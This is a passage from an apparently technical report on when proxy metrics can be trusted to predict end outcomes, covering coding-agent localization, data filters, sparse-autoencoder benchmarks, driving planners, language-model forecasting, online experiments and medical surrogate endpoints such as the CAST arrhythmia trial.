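| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 74.5% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| Average, both frameworks | 53.3% | 52.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 76.8% |

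SHERLOC's findings raised the resolve rate by 4.4 points on average. The paper's headline figure of 5.95 points uses the better result from two versions in each setting. One of those versions discards weak findings using a judge that has seen the real fix, which a deployed system would not have.

The gain depended heavily on the agent. The first file SHERLOC named was correct for 88.4% of issues. Without SHERLOC, Qwen3-Coder-Next's first file was correct for 56.2%, and adding SHERLOC's findings raised its resolve rate by about eight points. MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-Agent was already correct for 89.6%, and its resolve rate fell by four points with the findings. After correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement was significant in five of the ten settings. MiniMax-M2.5's five-point fall in OpenHands was also significant, but its fall in SWE-Agent was not.

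The paper's main text describes the shuffled results as close to the baseline, but its full table shows that they were lower in nine of the ten settings, by as much as 13.4 points. The agents evidently act on the findings they receive, even when those are about another bug, so the shuffled control is misleading as the only reference point. For example, MiniMax in SWE-Agent scored 9.4 points higher with SHERLOC's findings than with shuffled ones, but it would have scored higher still with none.

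The control could also have been harder. Nearly half of the issues come from Django and the rest from eleven other projects, so a finding drawn at random would come from a different project about three times in four and name files that the agent can't find. A wrong finding from the same project would be more like a real localizer's mistakes and might do more harm.

The oracle averaged 76.8%, even though perfect localization added very little in the SWE-Fixer experiment. SWE-Fixer's oracle supplied only the name of a file, while GPT-5.2's findings could include an explanation of the bug and a suggested repair. Some of the 19-point gap between SHERLOC and the oracle therefore comes from help with designing the fix. Testing an oracle that supplied only the right lines would show how much comes from better localization.

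Small differences in the quality of findings had a large effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 9.3 points in SWE-Agent with SHERLOC's findings, but lost 0.9 points with those from a weaker version of SHERLOC, which named a right file first for 78.6% of issues. The weaker version's diagnoses were probably worse too, so file accuracy alone may not explain the change.

Tamoyan and colleagues also looked at the 371 issues for which SHERLOC named exactly the right files. Agents resolved 82.5% of them when its line ranges covered every place that needed editing, and 59.9% when they didn't. But this compares different issues, and small, simple fixes are probably easier both to cover completely and to write, so correcting the line ranges might gain much less than 22.6 points. Measuring the gain would require a replacement test that gives agents the complete ranges for the 227 issues where SHERLOC's were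 incomplete.

A stage can also be worth having when accuracy stays the same. Qwen3-Coder-480B in SWE-Agent resolved 63.0% of issues with and without SHERLOC's findings, but total token use was 48% lower with them, including the tokens SHERLOC used.

### Models that choose training data

Developers often use one model, called a filter, to select the training data for another. The end result is the second model, so testing a new filter properly means training that model again. If the filter's own accuracy predicted how well the second model performs, developers could save a great deal of computing.

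*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) found that a filter's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, was uncorrelated with the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. The filters were CLIP models, which measure how well an image and a caption match. Each filter kept the best-matching pairs from a collection of 128 million taken from the web, and the researchers trained a new model on each selection with the same procedure. One filter with 30% lower accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP chose training data that was just as good.

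The filter's training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on ten million good pairs, then replaced a growing share of these with unfiltered web data. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but they became much worse at filtering as soon as a small share of the data was unfiltered. One possible reason is that ImageNet tests whether a model recognises clear pictures, while a filter has to give low scores to bad pairs.

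Later work supports the finding. In Shechter and Carmon (2025), *Filter Like You Test*, a large CLIP model was a worse filter than a smaller one, leading to 26.7% accuracy on ImageNet against 28.2%. Their own method, FLYT, trains the filter on its effect instead of on a proxy:

1. The filter gives each example in a batch a weight.
2. A second model takes one training step on the weighted batch.
3. The program measures the updated model's error on the target task.
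4. It adjusts the filter's weights in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

In Shechter and Carmon's tests, FLYT alone led to 31.6% accuracy, well below the 34.2% of the best single filter. But when they trained a program to combine twelve filtering scores, it gave FLYT's score the second-largest weight, and the combination reached 35.9%. Leaving out any one of the twelve made the result worse. A filter's accuracy on its own can therefore understate what it adds to a combination. Changing only how often the selected examples repeat during training then raised accuracy to 40.1%, a larger gain than the combination's gain over the best single filter.

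Text filters raise the same problem. A common type learns to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web text, so an obvious way to score it is by how closely the text it selects resembles the trusted collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that such filters improve the trained model's test results mainly by removing bad text, not by selecting text closer to the trusted collection.

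Replacing a stage can change two things at once, as *TBDFiltering* (2026) shows. Its filter led to better models than an earlier one did, but the two filters used different language models to judge quality. The paper calls the comparison inconclusive because the gain could come from the better judge.

The best filter can also depend on the model trained on its output. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters with no filter on about 670 million tokens of web text, measuring each trained model's prediction error on three other collections of text. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the filters beat the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text beat all five filters once training had repeated the text enough times. A team that tested filters only on the small model would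 have chosen one that made a large model worse after that much training.

Developers still have reason to filter for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter may become the best choice only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

### Limits of replacement tests

An oracle gives the later stages inputs that they would never get in practice. In one of the NoLiMa tests, for example, Gemma 3 received the evidence and nothing else, but no real search returns only the evidence. Retuning a later stage on oracle outputs can make the problem worse, because an editor that always receives the right file never learns to reject a wrong one. A more realistic oracle corrects only the stage's mistakes and keeps the rest of its output. For the help desk, it would replace the last of the ten search results with a right document whenever the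 search had found none. Correcting a random half of the mistakes also gives a better estimate of the gain from an achievable improvement.

The credit or blame a stage receives depends on the order in which stages are replaced. Leaving aside answers from memory, the help desk has 80% coverage and 85% selection accuracy, so it answers 68 of 100 questions correctly. Suppose that raising either to 100% leaves the other unchanged.

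| Order | Gain from perfect coverage | Gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage first | 17 | 15 |
| Selection first | 20 | 12 |

Both orders account for all 32 missing answers but divide them differently. Averaging over the orders gives 18.5 for coverage and 13.5 for selection, a reasonable summary of where the errors lie. The gains from the first replacement (17 for coverage and 12 for selection) are more useful for deciding what to work on next, because the other stage will still have its faults. Testing every combination of real and perfect stages takes 2ⁿ runs for n stages, so the help desk's four stages need 16.

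Each run can take a lot of compute, and the repair experiments with SHERLOC took about 7,900 GPU-hours. Teams can save some of this by storing each stage's output and rerunning only the inputs where the old and new outputs differ. If two localizers choose the same file for 400 of 500 issues and pass on nothing else, only the other 100 can affect the comparison, apart from randomness in the repair. Running the oracle first on a sample of inputs can save more, because if perfect output barely changes the result, there is little reason to test small improvements to that stage.

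## Testing a proxy across many systems and experiments

Rerunning a whole pipeline for every small change can take too much computing, so a team planning dozens of changes needs a proxy it can reuse. To test a candidate proxy, the team can collect past systems or changes with both a proxy score and an end result, then count how often the proxy favoured the better one. The count depends heavily on how similar the systems are, because a proxy that easily separates a good system from a bad one may be useless for choosing between two good ones.

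### Correlation across inputs, systems and changes

People who report that a metric correlates with accuracy may have compared any of three things:

- *Inputs.* Within one system, the inputs with higher proxy scores more often get right outputs. Bala's correlations between packed text and answer quality were of this kind.
- *Systems.* Systems with higher average proxy scores have higher accuracy.
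- *Changes.* Modifications that raise a system's proxy score also raise its accuracy.

A proxy can have one of these correlations without having the others. For example, Brabant's hypothetical metric of question difficulty correlates with answer quality across inputs but can't rank systems.

A strong correlation across systems can also hide failures on small changes. Suppose another shop has tried three search methods, each with two settings:

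| Search method | Setting | Top-10 accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | A | 40% | 52% |
| Keyword | B | 42% | 50% |
| Vector | A | 60% | 66% |
| Vector | B | 62% | 64% |
| Vector with reranking | A | 80% | 81% |
| Vector with reranking | B | 82% | 79% |

Across the six systems, top-10 accuracy and the share of right answers have a correlation of 0.99. But switching from setting A to setting B raised top-10 accuracy by two points and lowered the share of right answers by two points every time. Top-10 accuracy is therefore very useful for comparing search methods, but it consistently favors the worse setting. In ConRetroBert, template and reaction accuracy similarly rose together between training phases but moved in opposite directions between two close versions.

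### Correlation, direction and loss

Three measures of a proxy's record answer different questions. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the systems on the two scores. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. In the search example every d is 1 or −1, so ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs of systems that the proxy puts in the right order. In the search example it is 12 out of 15, or 80%, and the three errors are the three choices of setting. For past changes, the equivalent is the share in which the proxy and the end result moved in the same direction.

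The *loss* from following the proxy, often called regret, is the accuracy of the best available system minus the accuracy of the system with the best proxy score. The shop would pick reranking with setting B and lose two points of accuracy.

A proxy can correlate perfectly with the true gains and still get the direction of a change wrong. If it always overstates the gain by two points, the correlation is 1.0, but a change that lowers accuracy by one point looks like a one-point improvement. Measuring agreement in direction reveals this error but counts a 0.1-point mistake the same as a 10-point one, so the loss matters too.

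Agreement in direction also needs a baseline. If 95% of a team's past changes helped, approving every change without looking at any metric would agree with the end result 95% of the time. Noise in the end results limits how high the agreement rate can go. When the true gain equals one standard error of the measured gain, the measured gain has the wrong sign 16% of the time, so even a perfect proxy would appear right in only 84% of such cases.

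### An audit of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers can't measure the end result directly on a real model. For each token it reads, a language model computes lists of internal numbers, each 2,304 numbers long in Gemma 2 2B. A *sparse autoencoder* converts such a list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from it. Researchers hope that each entry of the long list, called a *latent*, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as French text. They don't know which concepts the language model uses, so they compare autoencoders by proxies, many of which are collected in a suite called SAEBench.

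Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these metrics:

- *Sparse probing* trains a simple classifier, for example of the profession a text describes, using only a few latents. High accuracy suggests that a few latents capture the concept.
- *sae-probes* does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a more careful way of training the classifier.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
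- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most for recognising one profession, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that profession than those for others.
- *Autointerp* tests whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active.
- *RAVEL* tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes.

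The first test measured noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any spread came from the metric itself. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The 2.78 would be 1.96 if s were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Averaging three runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its own formula.)

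The second test took 28 snapshots of each of four autoencoders, of two designs, during training. A good metric should rise over training if longer training makes a better autoencoder. This assumption is reasonable here because the autoencoders kept getting better at reconstructing their input.

The third test used artificial data. A program generated each list of numbers by adding up a few of 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these lists, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely the directions each one learned matched the true features. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this test couldn't include them.

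| Metric | Score on one autoencoder | Smallest reliable difference | Trend during training | Rank correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Rises | Not tested |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | Rises | 0.49 to 0.87 (16 latents) |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for 2 of 4 | 0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls for all 4 | −0.64 |
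| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | about 0.04 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls for all 4 | 0.60 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. At N = 500, both scores get worse the longer an autoencoder trains, and SCR tends to rank the artificial-data autoencoders backwards. At the usual N = 10, SCR does better but still scored a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at N = 10 rises with training, but the smallest difference it can reliably detect is larger than the score itself, and its correlation with the true match is essentially zero. At N = 500, TPP correlates well with the true match in directions but negatively (−0.49) with whether latents are active at the right times.

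Chanin also retested the metrics on three variants of the artificial data, where SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, so differences this large could arise by chance.

Even the better metrics miss some failures. Each autoencoder has an encoder, which produces the latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input. When Chanin scrambled the decoder of a real autoencoder, sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp gave almost exactly the same scores as before, because they use only the encoder. SCR and TPP are poor at ranking good autoencoders, but they can detect a broken one, and their scores dropped to about zero. Sparse probing also fails to separate autoencoders when scores are near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, although their match with the true features ranged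 from 0.56 to 0.79.

In the hardest test of the metrics, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, and trained each version three times. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that clearly exceeded training noise, and four of those seven measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds its input. On several others, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each version once would have been choosing largely by luck.

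The metrics also agreed less when the autoencoders were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across the four dissimilar autoencoders, but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka versions. Both figures are rough because each ranking contains only four autoencoders, and they measure agreement between proxies, not how accurate the proxies are. Noise alone could cause low agreement when the real differences are small. Whatever the cause, a researcher comparing close variants could get very different rankings depending on the metric.

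### Driving on recordings and in simulation

A driving planner takes camera images and other data and outputs the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. *Open-loop* tests compare this path with a recorded drive, in which other road users can't react to the planner. In *closed-loop* tests, the planner drives a simulated car, other road users react to it, and its early mistakes affect what happens later. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving but can take hours per planner.

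The traditional open-loop metric is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such metrics limited evidence of safe driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and closed-loop results over seven planners, but its own table gives −0.14. A good error measure should have a strongly negative correlation with closed-loop results. Both values are weaker than that, but seven planners are too few to rule out a strong correlation.

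They then studied a newer open-loop score from a benchmark called NAVSIM:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC rewards avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, and DAC rewards staying on the drivable area. TTC rewards keeping enough time to avoid a collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

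| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 0.98. The open-loop score puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order. DriveSuprim has the highest open-loop score, but its driving score is 6.1 points lower than SparseDriveV2's. Part of that gap may be noise, because closed-loop scores for the same planner can vary by about five points between runs.

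All three misordered pairs are among the five planners with the highest open-loop scores. The correlation falls to 0.60 within that group, and the score orders 7 of 10 pairs correctly. The high overall correlation therefore depends heavily on the three weakest planners, which nobody choosing a planner today would consider.

SafeDrive accounts for two of the errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses points in simulation for being slow. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of subtracting it from the driving score. SafeDrive also had a higher progress score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that moved ahead of it in the simulation ranking. It might be overcautious only when other cars react, but these data can't show that.

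They also found that a simpler formula, NC × DAC × EP, has the same correlation of 0.90. So do DAC × EP and DAC + EP. With only eight planners, many formulas produce the same ranking, so the result doesn't show that comfort and time to collision are unnecessary. All eight scored at least 99.9 on comfort, so comfort barely affects their ranking, but it could matter if a future planner braked harshly.

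The eight planners differ in their sensors, neural networks and training data, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of small changes to one of them. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead compared 20 checkpoints from late in training, drawn from two versions of a single planner. The overall open-loop score and the progress score correlated positively with closed-loop driving, but the scores for avoiding collisions, time to collision and comfort correlated negatively. Choosing the checkpoint that looked safest on recordings would therefore have tended to give worse driving in simulation.

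Guo and colleagues suggest that the collision scores are misleading because recorded road users can't react to the car. Comfort may be misleading because the simulated routes are full of hazards that call for hard braking. Across the eight planners in the other study, the collision score correlated positively with driving (0.45). The difference in sign could come from comparing checkpoints instead of planners, but the two studies also computed the collision score on different recordings. With 20 checkpoints, any correlation weaker than about 0.44 could easily be chance.

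A proxy can also work better within a family of systems than across families. Wang and colleagues cite research at the self-driving company Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as one type of model grew, but not across different types of model.

### Forecasting the performance of language models

Developers of language models need proxies because a full training run can cost millions of dollars and small models fail most hard tests. The usual proxy is *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next in ordinary text. Patel and colleagues replaced ordinary text with worked solutions to the kind of problem developers want the model to solve. The tested model is given a solution written by a stronger model, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. At each token, a program records how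 well the tested model predicted the next one, for instance whether that next token was among its five most likely guesses.

They combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. A program can compute all 80 resulting proxies from a single reading of each solution.

In the first experiment, they ranked 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They fitted each proxy on four tests and checked it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible splits.

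| Proxy | Average rank correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The check on new tests is a good precaution, because 80 statistics can fit almost any ranking of 18 models by chance. But most of the 18 models were also used to fit the proxy, and a model that does well on four tests will probably do well on the other two. The main comparison leaves out the obvious baseline of ranking the models by their average accuracy on the four known tests. Without that baseline, the 0.81 doesn't show how much the token statistics add for a developer who already has those results.

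The second experiment is closer to a decision developers make repeatedly, which is choosing training text. Patel and colleagues used the proxies to predict which of 25 collections would produce the best model with a billion parameters. They scored much smaller models from DataDecide, an existing set of models that other researchers had trained on each collection. The best proxy ordered more than 85% of the 300 pairs of collections correctly while using about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed to train the large models. Testing the small models directly took roughly 10,000 times more computing than the proxy to do as well. This proxy was the best of many compared on the same 25 collections, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

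The third experiment used early checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 percentage points with the proxies, compared with 5.9 with cross-entropy loss and 5.5 with the amount of training alone. However, the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they were off by 6.9 points, while a curve based on the amount of training was almost exactly right.

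No single statistic was the best proxy for every use. The one chosen most often for ranking different models measured how well a model predicted rare tokens, while the best one for choosing training text gave more weight to common tokens. Patel and colleagues therefore expect developers to select a proxy for each use, which means developers would also need to validate it for each use.

### Past experiments on users

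Companies that run websites and apps often have records of many past experiments, in which they gave a change to a random group of users and compared them with everyone else. The outcome they care about, such as whether customers stay for a year, takes too long to measure, so they decide whether to keep a change using an early proxy, such as the number of visits. Once the outcome is known, they can compare each change's effect on the proxy with its effect on the outcome.

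Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes scoring a proxy on such a record by

R = 0.6 · (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.2 · DA + 0.2 · (1 − FR).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two effects across experiments, and DA is the share of experiments where they have the same sign. FR, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups where the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect. For example, a change might raise viewing time among new users but lower it among heavy users, which an average over all users would hide.

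Amudala tested this on 80 simulated experiments, 50 built from advertising data and 30 from a video service. One early measure of engagement had a correlation of only 0.42 with the long-term effect in the advertising data and 0.22 in the video data. But it moved in the same direction as the long-term effect in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones. Amudala concludes that agreement in direction matters more for decisions than the size of the correlation.

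The argument is sound for a yes-or-no decision to launch a change, but these experiments hardly test it. The long-term effect was positive in 79 of the 80 experiments, and following the proxy would have meant launching in all 80. A company that always launched without measuring anything would have done equally well. The 50 advertising experiments also all test the same change, because Amudala made them by randomly dividing a single trial. The true effect is therefore the same in all of them, and the measured effects differ only by chance. The correlation of 0.42 mostly reflects differences between users, since people who visit a site are more likely to buy something. To learn whether changes that raise visits also raise purchases, a company needs a record of different changes, including some that did harm.

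Researchers at Meta had such a record. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a method and software package that check a proxy at four levels:

1. *Representativity:* do the cases with known outcomes resemble all the cases the proxy will score?
2. *Unit:* does the proxy match the outcome for individual cases?
3. *Estimate:* does it give the right total or average within one experiment?
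4. *Domain:* does the relationship between proxy and outcome hold across experiments, places or periods?

One team needed more than 60 days to find out whether a change affected unpaid bills, so it used a model that predicted the outcome immediately as a proxy. The model's predictions for individual cases were too noisy to pass the unit-level checks of precision. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variance in the real effects and had the right sign in 23 of the 27. A proxy can therefore predict individual cases poorly and still be useful for judging changes, because errors in individual cases partly cancel in an average.

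The proxy predicted the size of effects less reliably than their sign. When Darmon and colleagues predicted each comparison from the others, the average error was about twice the typical standard error of a measured effect. The team therefore uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the real outcome when it needs to know by how much. The signs agreed in 23 of 27 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from 68% to 94% if the comparisons are independent. Meta also altered the published figures to protect confidential data, so they are only approximate.

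In another application, the checks led the researchers to reject all three candidate proxies. They wanted to estimate how common scam accounts were on a messaging platform, but the expert-labelled accounts came from a review queue full of suspicious ones. Experts had judged 31.9% of these accounts to be scams. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. They would have approved one of the proxies if they had skipped the first level of checks, because it agreed well with the experts on the queue. After reweighting, it caught only 17% of scams.

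If the labelled cases are representative, a proxy with a steady bias can still be useful, because a correction can remove the bias:

corrected estimate = proxy on all cases + (outcome − proxy) on the labelled cases.

Suppose an automatic grader marks 75% of a help desk's 20,000 answers as right. On a random 500 of them, it marks 77% as right, while human graders mark 72%. The corrected estimate is 75 + (72 − 77), or 70%. *proxymate* applies this correction only when its checks find a bias, since correcting an accurate proxy adds noise. In the scam data, applying the same formula too early reduced one proxy's estimate only from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted figure, because the labelled accounts weren't representative.

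### A protocol for repeated use

These cases suggest the following procedure for a team that wants to decide by a proxy:

1. Define the decision. "Choose between settings of our current search" needs a different record from "choose a search method".
2. Collect past systems or changes of that kind, including the rejected ones. If the team kept only changes that raised the proxy, its record has no cases in which the proxy fell and accuracy rose.
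3. Measure both scores with the same later stages, and repeat some runs to find out how much each score varies by chance.
4. Calculate the agreement in direction and the loss from following the proxy, and compare them with simple rules such as approving everything. Count helpful and harmful changes separately.
5. If the team chose the proxy from several candidates, check it on systems that played no part in the choice. Leaving out a whole family of systems at a time shows whether the proxy works on a new family.
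6. Set a minimum difference. In the driving data, the open-loop score correctly ordered all 16 pairs that differed by more than 3 points, but only 9 of the 12 closer pairs. When two systems are closer than the minimum, run both to the end and use a paired comparison.
7. Keep running a random sample of changes to the end, including some that the proxy would reject.

Darmon and colleagues consider fewer than five experiments too few to judge whether a relationship is stable. With ten or more, the estimated relationship usually stabilizes, but below about 30 they recommend resampling whole experiments to get reliable error margins. Estimating how often the proxy and the outcome move in the same direction takes more data. If a proxy correctly predicted the direction for 85 of 100 past changes, the 95% interval for its accuracy still runs from 77% to 91%. A good record also doesn't show that the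 proxy causes the outcome, so the relationship may not hold for a new kind of change.

Meta's more experienced teams rerun the checks for each new version of a proxy, and Darmon and colleagues advise keeping the data and sampling system from the first validation for that purpose. A team should also repeat the validation when:

- it replaces or retrains a later stage, such as the reader;
- it wants to compare a kind of system that isn't in the record;
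- the proxy approaches its ceiling, as sparse probing did at 0.99;
- typical gains become smaller than those in the record;
- the inputs change, for instance because the shop starts selling to another country;
- it starts training or tuning systems to raise the proxy;
- the random end-to-end checks disagree with the proxy more often than the record predicts.

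## Why a proxy that correlates with the outcome can still mislead

Medical researchers were the first to formally study why a proxy with a good record can still mislead. A trial can take years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. When this measure replaces the outcome that matters to patients, they call it a *surrogate endpoint*.

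### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats therefore looked like a way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with three drugs, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the result.

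In the first phase, doctors tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The drugs initially suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main phase, in which the researchers randomly gave each one either a drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in every patient whose survival the trial went on to compare. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, gave these results after ten months on average:

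| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

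Flecainide slows the electrical signals that make the heart contract. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues explain in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) that in muscle that is short of blood, this can let a signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. The drug probably affected survival in a way that counting extra beats doesn't measure. Karakasis and colleagues also argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely, since only about a fifth of the trial's patients had normal pumping strength. But the evidence that flecainide is safe for more stable patients is mostly observational.

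### What a perfect proxy would have to do

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

To make this checkable, Prentice required that once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the outcome, then

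P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The proxy must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) adds Prentice's condition that a treatment effect on the proxy must change the average risk of the outcome. Suppressing extra beats fails the main condition. If it had held, fewer extra beats would have meant fewer deaths.

In a pipeline, Z is the old or new version of a stage. In the help desk's record of losses, the old search found a right document for 86 questions, and the reader relied on one for 68 of them (79%). The new search found one for 90 questions, and the reader relied on one for 66 of them (73%). If finding a right document were a perfect proxy for the reader relying on one, the two percentages would be equal apart from chance.

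With so few questions, though, the difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 6.4, treating the two groups as independent. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 7. Medical trials have the same problem. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites lack of statistical power as a main reason why a single trial can rarely verify the criterion. Verifying it requires showing that no effect remains, and a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect.

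More data wouldn't solve every problem. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the proxy and the outcome. In the help desk's case, an easy question may be both easier to search for and easier to answer. If the new search finds documents for harder questions, the reader's success rate on questions with a document will fall even if no individual answer gets worse, so the criterion would reject a harmless change.

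*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows with a counterexample that the criterion can also hold for a whole population while the treatment harms some people in it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### Comparing effects across trials

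Statisticians later turned to the more testable question of whether, across many trials, treatments with larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome. This is separate from whether patients with better proxy scores do better. The clearest example in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) is drug treatment given before breast cancer surgery. Patients with no invasive cancer left at surgery had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44), but treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients didn't reliably reduce those events.

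The table shows R², the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that effects on the proxy explain.

| Proxy and outcome | Trials | Patients | R² across trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, for survival without relapse or other events (breast) | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without disease, for overall survival (HER2-positive breast) | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
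| Survival without progression, for overall survival (colorectal, earlier trials) | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Same proxy and outcome (colorectal, later trials) | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The first result comes from only twelve trials, and critics objected that those trials compared very different treatments, but even the top of the interval is low. The second result left out one outlying trial, so 0.85 may be somewhat too high.

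Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a proxy can predict patients' outcomes without predicting how a treatment will affect them. A treatment can affect survival directly, as the arrhythmia drugs did. Patients with mild disease may have both better proxy scores and longer lives, whatever treatment they get. Doctors also react to the proxy. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients who still have cancer, those patients may catch up, shrinking the benefit of the better first treatment.

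Doctors' reactions may also explain the fall in the colorectal results. Progression predicted survival well when patients had few further treatments to try, but less well once they had more. Similarly, a search metric can predict end-task accuracy less well after a team replaces a reader that searches once with an agent that searches again after a poor result.

Past trials can also show the smallest gain on the proxy from which one can conclude that the outcome improves too, which Weir and Taylor describe as the *surrogate threshold effect*. Suppose a shop's past changes show that answer accuracy usually rises by half the gain in recall, give or take 2 points. Recall then has to rise by more than 4 points before the shop can be confident that its answers will improve.

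### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a change improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its example. The paradox can also occur without a hidden side effect.

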